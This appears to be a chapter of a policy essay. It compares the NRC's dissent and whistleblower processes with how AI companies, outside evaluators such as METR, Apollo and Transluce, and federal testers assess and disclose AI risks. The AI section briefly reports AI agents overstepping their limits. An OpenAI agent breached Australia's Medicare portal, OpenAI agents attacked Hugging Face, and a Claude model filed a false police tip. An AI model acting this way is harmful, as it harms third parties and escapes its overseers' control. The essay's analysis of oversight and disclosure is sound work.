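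Employees use non-concurrence to object to a document while it is still a draft. Under the procedure that the NRC (2020) adopted, an employee who had helped to write or review the document first discussed the disagreement with a supervisor. If that failed, the employee explained the objection on a form, which was attached to the draft so that everyone who still had to approve it could read it. A senior manager one level above the person signing the document decided the case. The signer could then sign the document or send it back, though the rules also allowed signing before the case closed. If the document went to the commissioners, the form went with it. The form became public only if the employee asked for its release and managers agreed, and managers could remove parts of it.

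A differing professional opinion challenges a position that the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2023) laid down this sequence:

1. The employee submitted the objection in writing, and the programme's manager assigned it to the head of an office or region.
2. A panel of employees who knew the subject reviewed the objection and made recommendations. The objector had a part in setting up the panel.
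3. The head of the office or region, or a deputy, made the decision and explained it to the objector.
4. The objector could appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff manager, or to the commissioners if the office reported directly to them.

The NRC aimed to finish the first decision within 135 business days and an appeal within 77. Together that is

(135 + 77) ÷ 5 ≈ 42 weeks,

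or nearly ten months, and managers could grant extensions. The agency could act sooner on an immediate danger. Publication was again at its discretion, and its weekly report summarised only the cases it had made public.

Under these rules, a panel would have had to examine Stephen Hanauer's 1972 proposal to stop accepting pressure-suppression containments, including the technical points that Joseph Hendrie's short reply left unanswered, and Hanauer could have appealed. But managers responsible for licensing would still have made the final decision, and the public might have seen none of it. Contractors can submit a differing professional opinion but cannot use the non-concurrence process, so a laboratory scientist in Philip Rittenhouse's position could challenge a finished rule but could not file a non-concurrence on a draft.

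### Who uses the channels

An NRC chart shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019. The agency had roughly 3,000 employees or more, so that is fewer than one a year for every hundred employees. The low number could mean that employees settle most disagreements in conversation, as the NRC intends, or that they are afraid to file.

Staff surveys suggest that fear was part of the reason. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the NRC for decades, drew on the agency's own surveys, in which 13 percent of employees feared reprisal in 2015. Only 15 percent said they would use the differing opinion programme, and 53 percent thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. GAO had found that 8 percent of reviewers felt unable to object in 1978, but it asked a different question and surveyed only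 part of the staff, so the figures do not show that fear had grown.

In 2018 the NRC completed a study of reprisals against employees who raised concerns, and it used the results to rewrite both formal dissent procedures. It also told managers not to hold an objector responsible for delaying a document. An objection delays work even when nobody resents it, and Kemeny's investigators would have recognised the pressure this creates.

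### The law on retaliation

In the AEC's time, contractors' employees who lost their jobs after raising safety concerns found it very hard to prove why. Congress made this easier in 1978 by adding worker protection to the Energy Reorganization Act. The Act bars employers from dismissing or penalising nuclear workers for reporting a safety violation, refusing to take part in one or testifying about it. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages.

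Since 1992 the worker has only had to show that the report contributed to the penalty. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty without the report. This shifts much of the burden of explaining a reorganisation or budget cut from the worker to the employer. Congress extended the protection to the NRC's own employees in 2005.

The NRC also polices retaliation at the plants it regulates. In the 1990s, inquiries at the Millstone plant in Connecticut found that safety problems had built up because workers feared their managers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), the NRC fined the plant's owner a then-record $2.1 million for the safety problems and made it hire an independent firm to oversee its employee concerns programme. The group mainly criticises the NRC for correcting this fear better in companies than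 in its own offices.

The agency was still doing this work in 2026, when the NRC (2026) told the nuclear company Holtec that an inspection had found a "chilled work environment", meaning that workers were reluctant to raise concerns. At Palisades, a Michigan plant that Holtec has been bringing back from retirement, the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) counts one allegation from workers or anonymous sources in 2022, eight in 2025 and twelve in the first nine months of 2026. The rise does not prove that conditions worsened, because the restart brought more work to the site. Frightened workers might also make fewer allegations. The national figures are ambiguous in the same way. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) found that NRC investigations of alleged retaliation rose in fiscal year 2025 but stayed well below their pre-pandemic level.

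### Efficiency joins the mission

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. The law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC approved a new statement in January 2025. The change gave NRC staff a formal reason to consider what society would lose if they refused an approval, though it did not give the agency the AEC's duty to develop reactors.

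President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC at most eighteen months to decide on an application for a new reactor and required it to revise its regulations wholesale. Trump complained in the order that only two of the reactors the agency had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

Supporters of the changes argue that a regulator can do harm by refusing or delaying a plant as well as by approving a bad one. If a reactor would replace a coal plant, people breathe dirtier air while the application waits. An agency that answers only for nuclear accidents has little reason to count that harm. In a statement from the NRC (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, called the order "the catalyst" for faster licensing. The statement described an agency "built for speed without sacrificing safety".

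The complaint that the NRC is slow is decades old and has some merit. In 1978 reviewers told GAO that at least 40 percent of the work on an operating licence repeated work done for the construction permit. GAO also found that the NRC imposed many new requirements before anyone had properly estimated their cost. But the count of reactors since 1978 is weak evidence against the agency, because orders had already collapsed and the NRC expected only one or two new applications in 1978. Staats listed changing regulations, weaker demand for power, rising construction costs and public opposition among the causes of the industry's uncertainty.

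### The independence of the commissioners

In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. The 1974 act had allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he was given no such cause. The White House replied that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction. That is the usual argument for a single administrator, and much of what the Kemeny Commission had wanted in 1979. But John Palfrey and Thomas Murray, the commissioners who objected to the AEC's handling of unwelcome findings, disagreed with their colleagues, and commissioners who can be dismissed for disagreeing have more reason to keep their disagreements private.

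The NRC had five commissioners again by early 2026. In 2025 the agency had what Morgan Lewis called an unprecedented number of vacancies among senior staff, many of which it has since filled. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, called on the NRC to assess its workforce needs better before an expected surge of applications for advanced reactors. Staffing also matters to dissenters because review panels need experienced people with time to spare.

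Some reactors can now start without an NRC licence. A companion order of May 2025 directed the Department of Energy to approve privately built test reactors under its own authority. The department succeeded the side of the AEC that developed reactors, so the agency promoting these projects again judges their safety. The reactors are not commercial power plants, but their results could support later NRC licensing under a rule on government test data that the NRC (2026) proposed in April 2026. Real operating data would have answered many of the doubts of the 1970s. The usefulness of the new data will depend on whether NRC reviewers remain free to question them.

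### Fewer places to raise a doubt

Critics fear that promotional goals are returning. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, a legal news report, describes the executive order as directing the NRC to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". The changes also affect several of the places where unwelcome findings came to light in the past:

- The ACRS must cut its work to the legal minimum and concentrate on licensing issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy", according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*. In 1965 and 1966 it had raised its doubts about pressure vessels and melted cores while reviewing fairly ordinary applications.
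- The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules for the hearings that the agency must hold on certain licences even if nobody objects. Congress had first required such hearings in 1957, after the quarrel over the Fermi letter.
- Inspectors will spend 38 percent fewer hours a year on direct inspections, as Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reported. Nieh said that the cut reflected the industry's good safety record.
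- The March 2026 revision of the differing views programme is meant to reduce "significantly" the time each case takes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

Each change has a plausible defence. Ten months is a long wait for an answer, and a slow process can discourage the objector as well as the applicant. In *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture*, which drew on a workshop of former commissioners, managers and staff, Lutz and Cole (2025) also called for quicker decisions on differing opinions and ways to end a case early. A faster process would help objectors if managers answered them sooner, but not if panels had less time to examine the evidence.

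The NRC is changing all of these at once while also rewriting the rules that its staff might object to. By September 2026 it had proposed nearly all the rules the order required, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. One would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit, with fixed thresholds. Scientists have disagreed about low doses since before John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin challenged the AEC in 1969, so some NRC specialists may well disagree with the change.

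On 18 September 2026 Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked how it was handling such disagreements. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the agency had assessed the combined effect on safety. They requested every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the changes, with the managers' replies, and every related letter from the ACRS. They gave the NRC 15 days to answer.

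## 2023-2026: Parallels in how AI risks are assessed and disclosed

The companies that build the most capable AI models also write most of the assessments of how dangerous those models are. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, compete to build better models and decide for themselves whether a new one is safe enough to use. Neither needs a licence like those the NRC issues for reactors. The AEC's commissioners also judged the safety of a technology they were trying to promote. This conflict of interest is a reason to suspect suppression, but it does not show that AI companies withhold findings as the AEC did.

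### Companies judge their own models

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to what its models could do, and OpenAI followed with a draft policy in December. The policies were meant to set thresholds in advance, so that a company would already know how to respond when a model became capable of something dangerous. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI has begun to write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

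If AI models speed up AI research, their successors may improve faster than anyone can test them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit organisation in California that tests AI models, reviewed the argument in detail and did not think that Anthropic's report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release suggested that the model could not do such research.

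The AEC had also filled gaps in its data with expert opinion. In 1965 its consultants turned such opinions into "quasi-probabilities" of a reactor catastrophe, which the agency kept in its files. Anthropic, by contrast, published its weak evidence, and METR published its criticism. METR also released two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained the differences. The AEC had persuaded its Ergen task force to make its 1967 report more reassuring, and the public saw only the final text.

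Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, is closer to the AEC's practice. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR could read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

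METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the errors in such an estimate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. A factor of two is then

(2 − 1.97) ÷ 0.3 = 0.1

standard deviations above the estimate, and the chance that the true figure is higher is about 46 percent. Anthropic's own odds would have been lower, since it suspected that its estimate was too high. But few readers of the public sentence would have guessed that the question was so close.

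Glenn Seaborg's 1965 letter to Congress, which left out the $17 billion damage estimate, was accurate and uninformative in the same way. But his omission hid a much larger gap, and the public waited eight years for the AEC's files, whereas it learned of Anthropic's private wording about three months after the report.

The difference between "almost two" and "about two" mattered because Anthropic had set itself thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wants companies to honour such thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that companies rushing to release a model will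 find reasons for an exception. Commissioner Harold Vance found a reason for an exception when he voted for the Fermi permit in 1956.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Anthropic has given METR much closer access than most outside evaluators have had. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. METR would examine the information and publish its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) pointed out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions.

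Three weeks later METR published a report that shows how much a company can remove even without veto power. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff were at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They did not try the unreleased models.

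Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could explain part of its reasoning. An index that combines scores from many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR called its overall conclusion highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

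In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

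Seaborg's readers in 1965 also received a conclusion without the evidence, but they did not know how much evidence existed. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and disclosed that its team was not unanimous. The AEC's commissioners had refused to mention their split vote on the Fermi permit, and John Palfrey told a critic in 1965 that no new accident study existed.

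This is a large advantage over the AEC's practice, because people who know that a company has withheld something can ask for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and urged Congress to subpoena the company for the full report. In 1965 only the Joint Committee could have made such a demand of the AEC, and its chairman had already approved the short letter.

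Evaluators sometimes lose less of their evidence. Early in 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from the gaps it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI promised something similar to Anthropic's arrangement but has so far given less. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them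 to delay publication.

Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

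| Evaluator and company | Limits on access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic could refuse individual requests | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | An agreed scope and a list of approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence | How redactions affect its conclusions |
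| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI decides on each request for more | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What it requested, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

Transluce's terms bar it from publishing any results on internal models, which a company can use long before the public hears of them. Similarly, the ACRS's duty to publish did not cover general warnings like the one it held back in 1966. But Transluce announced its restriction before it started work, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

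After 1957, the law required the ACRS to exist and to publish, so the AEC could not dissolve the committee when its advice became inconvenient. None of these evaluators has that protection. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. That describes METR's weak position fairly, but it underrates what METR has done with its access. Less than two months after Gyges wrote, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company had set itself.

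Publication also does not guarantee that anyone will act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. After 1957, the AEC could still overrule the ACRS, but it had to do so publicly in a formal licensing case, and AI companies have no equivalent process.

### Talking to employees

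The AEC's reactor developers allegedly forbade safety researchers to contact the regulators directly. OpenAI has set formal limits on similar conversations between its employees and outside assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

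Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This could prevent mistakes, because one engineer's remark may be wrong or out of date. It also lets the company withhold confirmation of an accurate but unwelcome remark. Apollo may disclose such a refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that nobody has yet agreed on standards for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even if this is true, the rule makes it harder for an employee to tell an assessor something that managers do not know about or would rather not discuss. Philip Rittenhouse's 1972 testimony was effective largely because he named colleagues who shared his doubts about emergency cooling.

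### Who pays for the checking

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in September 2026, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better than this arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

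METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they are assessing, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still depend on those companies for other things. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

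Gyges also raises the problem of personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Members of the ACRS, too, knew the people who built reactors and wanted nuclear power to succeed, but they still sent several warnings the industry disliked. Experts with no connection to the developers are hard to find because few people understand the most advanced AI models, just as few understood reactors in the 1950s.

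A more basic limit is the number of evaluators. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or

2.5 × 11 ≈ 28 weeks

of one person's work. The AEC had 540 regulatory staff in 1971 and still struggled to keep up with the applications. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts both about the evaluators' independence and about the science they use. More access would help with neither if there are too few people to use it, or if their tests are not good enough.

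The AEC's regulators depended on the reactor developers for their experiments. No outsider in 1971 could break a reactor's main pipe to see whether the emergency cooling water arrived. AI evaluators depend less on developers when a model is already on sale, because anyone can test it. METR used its own tests to reach a conclusion about Anthropic's February report, and the company's evidence could not have supported that conclusion. For unreleased models, evaluators still depend on the developer.

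### Incidents that came out late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

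A month after the breach, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

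These delays are about as long as the AEC's in 1971, when the public waited three months to learn of the failed cooling tests in Idaho. But AEC officials knew the results during those months and did not want them discussed publicly. For part of its delay, Anthropic had not yet noticed what its model had done, so it was not suppressing the incident then. Poor monitoring may still leave the people affected just as uninformed as suppression would.

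The delays also differ in who had to be told. The owner of the San Onofre plant told the AEC about its 1973 accident the same day, but the public waited a month. Since 1975 the NRC has had to report abnormal events to Congress, at first quarterly and later annually. California now requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition mostly concerns death, injury and signs of catastrophic risk, so a false police tip that harmed nobody would probably fall outside it.

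OpenAI has nevertheless disclosed many failures. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 published cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The list shows that OpenAI is not trying to hide every failure. But the AEC also released a great deal of internal criticism for the cooling hearings, so extensive disclosure does not rule out selective withholding.

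### A federal tester that also promotes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and announced new duties. CAISI would test models for national security risks, including their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also support American innovation, help American companies dominate international standards, and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

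CAISI therefore combines promotion with testing, as the AEC did. Its conflict of interest has a different effect, because Lutnick planned for it to work with developers through voluntary agreements. Developers did not need its approval, so it could not approve a dangerous model too readily, as the AEC could with a reactor. The greater risk is that it tests too little or withholds results that would embarrass an American company. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, was already criticizing government testing in April 2026, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

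Some evidence suggests that federal officials have withheld an AI study for political reasons. In August 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, had prepared but not published a report on an exercise held at a computer security conference in October 2024. Researchers in the exercise found 139 new ways to make several AI systems misbehave. People familiar with the matter told Knight that officials had held back this and other AI documents near the end of the Biden administration because they feared a clash with the incoming administration.

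If that account is right, the decision closely resembles the AEC's treatment of its 1965 accident study, since officials in both cases left finished or nearly finished work unpublished because of how others might react. The evidence of motive is much weaker in the AI case, because Knight relied on anonymous sources, whereas historians have the AEC's minutes, drafts and letters. A list of ways to make AI systems misbehave might also help people misuse them, although the agency could have described the general weaknesses without the details.

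The government has relied more on companies' promises. In 2026 Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves each company to settle the terms of access and publication with its evaluators.

### Employees who speak out

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI dropped it and released most former employees from their promises.

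The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements, create an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them well because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

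The AEC's dissenters had the same difficulty. Morris Rosen doubted the computer programs but did not accuse anyone of a crime, and the AEC could legally leave an unclassified study unpublished. But a researcher at Oak Ridge or Idaho could lose a salary, while an AI researcher may own shares whose value depends on the company's success. Carl Hocevar resigned in 1974 and immediately joined the AEC's critics. Under OpenAI's old terms, an employee who did the same could have lost part of what they had earned over several years.

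A more recent dispute is harder to judge. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) links them to the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni published a letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They wrote that the company's statements about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

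OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reported both accounts. The public evidence does not show which is right. A company must protect some secrets, and a researcher who reveals them may deserve dismissal whatever the motive. But an employee who has concluded that managers are not listening may see an outside safety organisation as the obvious place to go.

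The AEC's motive was similarly uncertain when it reassigned Rosen and Robert Colmar in 1972, at the same time as a general reorganisation. OpenAI's decision was more severe, since the AEC kept both men on its staff. The three researchers could also reply publicly within days, while Rosen and Colmar's loss of influence became public through a journalist. Despite these differences, colleagues may still decide to say less, even if the dismissals were justified.

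Lawmakers have begun to protect AI employees who report dangers, and sooner than they did for nuclear workers, whom Congress first protected in 1978, twenty-four years after it opened nuclear power to private firms. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. When an employee claims to have been punished for reporting, the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the company, as has been the case for nuclear workers since 1992.

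The California law covers only employees who work on assessing or managing the most serious risks, so an engineer in another department who notices a danger may have to rely on more general laws. It also doesn't protect employees who report to journalists or outside safety organisations. The European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that covered more workers and dangers than the California law and let workers file complaints with the Department of Labor, as nuclear workers can.

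### How far a reactor agency resembles an AI company

Scholars had often compared AI with nuclear technology before these disputes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. Much of this literature is about the atomic bomb, arms races and treaties, which have little to do with a regulator's files. A newer group of studies, which Hatz finds "quite optimistic", examines domestic safety rules, including the NRC's, as possible models for AI. The AEC's history gives some reasons for caution. The NRC kept part of the AEC's promotional outlook even after Congress separated it from the reactor developers. Some scholars also look to nuclear liability law as a precedent for AI, but the Price-Anderson Act's $500 million limit was originally picked as the midpoint between zero and $1 billion.

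Critics object that nuclear technology and AI are too different to compare. A reactor has one main purpose and a fixed location, while AI has uses across the economy and is largely software that is easy to copy. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers much more than they did about the bomb's. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can still show what not to do. That is reasonable here, because the AEC's failures came less from nuclear technology than from who controlled the evidence. But the AEC is a single case, so we cannot test which of its features did the harm.

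Competition is the difference that matters most to disclosure, because it can push AI developers to disclose more but also give them a reason to withhold information. The AEC had no rival that could embarrass it by being more open. Altman promised access after Anthropic had, and critics could then compare OpenAI's terms with both promises. But the AEC also could not claim that its 1965 figures would help a competitor. Anthropic gave that reason for most of its redactions in November 2026, and any developer can use it.

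The speed of AI development also makes short delays more harmful. Brookhaven's damage estimate was still useful when the AEC released it eight years later, because utilities were building the large reactors it had described, but AI companies can replace a model in months. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, a three-month delay now covers about as much change as a six-month delay did before October 2025.

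AI developers sometimes have a better reason for silence than the AEC had. Nobody could have used a figure of $17 billion or 45,000 deaths to cause a reactor accident, so the AEC mainly feared alarm and political opposition. A new method of breaking into computers, however, could cause harm as soon as a company published it. Even then, the company can usually disclose the consequences and dates without the method, as the accounts of the Medicare breach show.

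Anthropic's redactions are harder to classify. Information about speeding up AI research could help rivals move faster, and in September 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to protect it even without safety concerns. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it. At OpenAI, an assessor that objects to a redaction can appeal to the company's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neither arrangement lets anyone outside the organisation make the decision.
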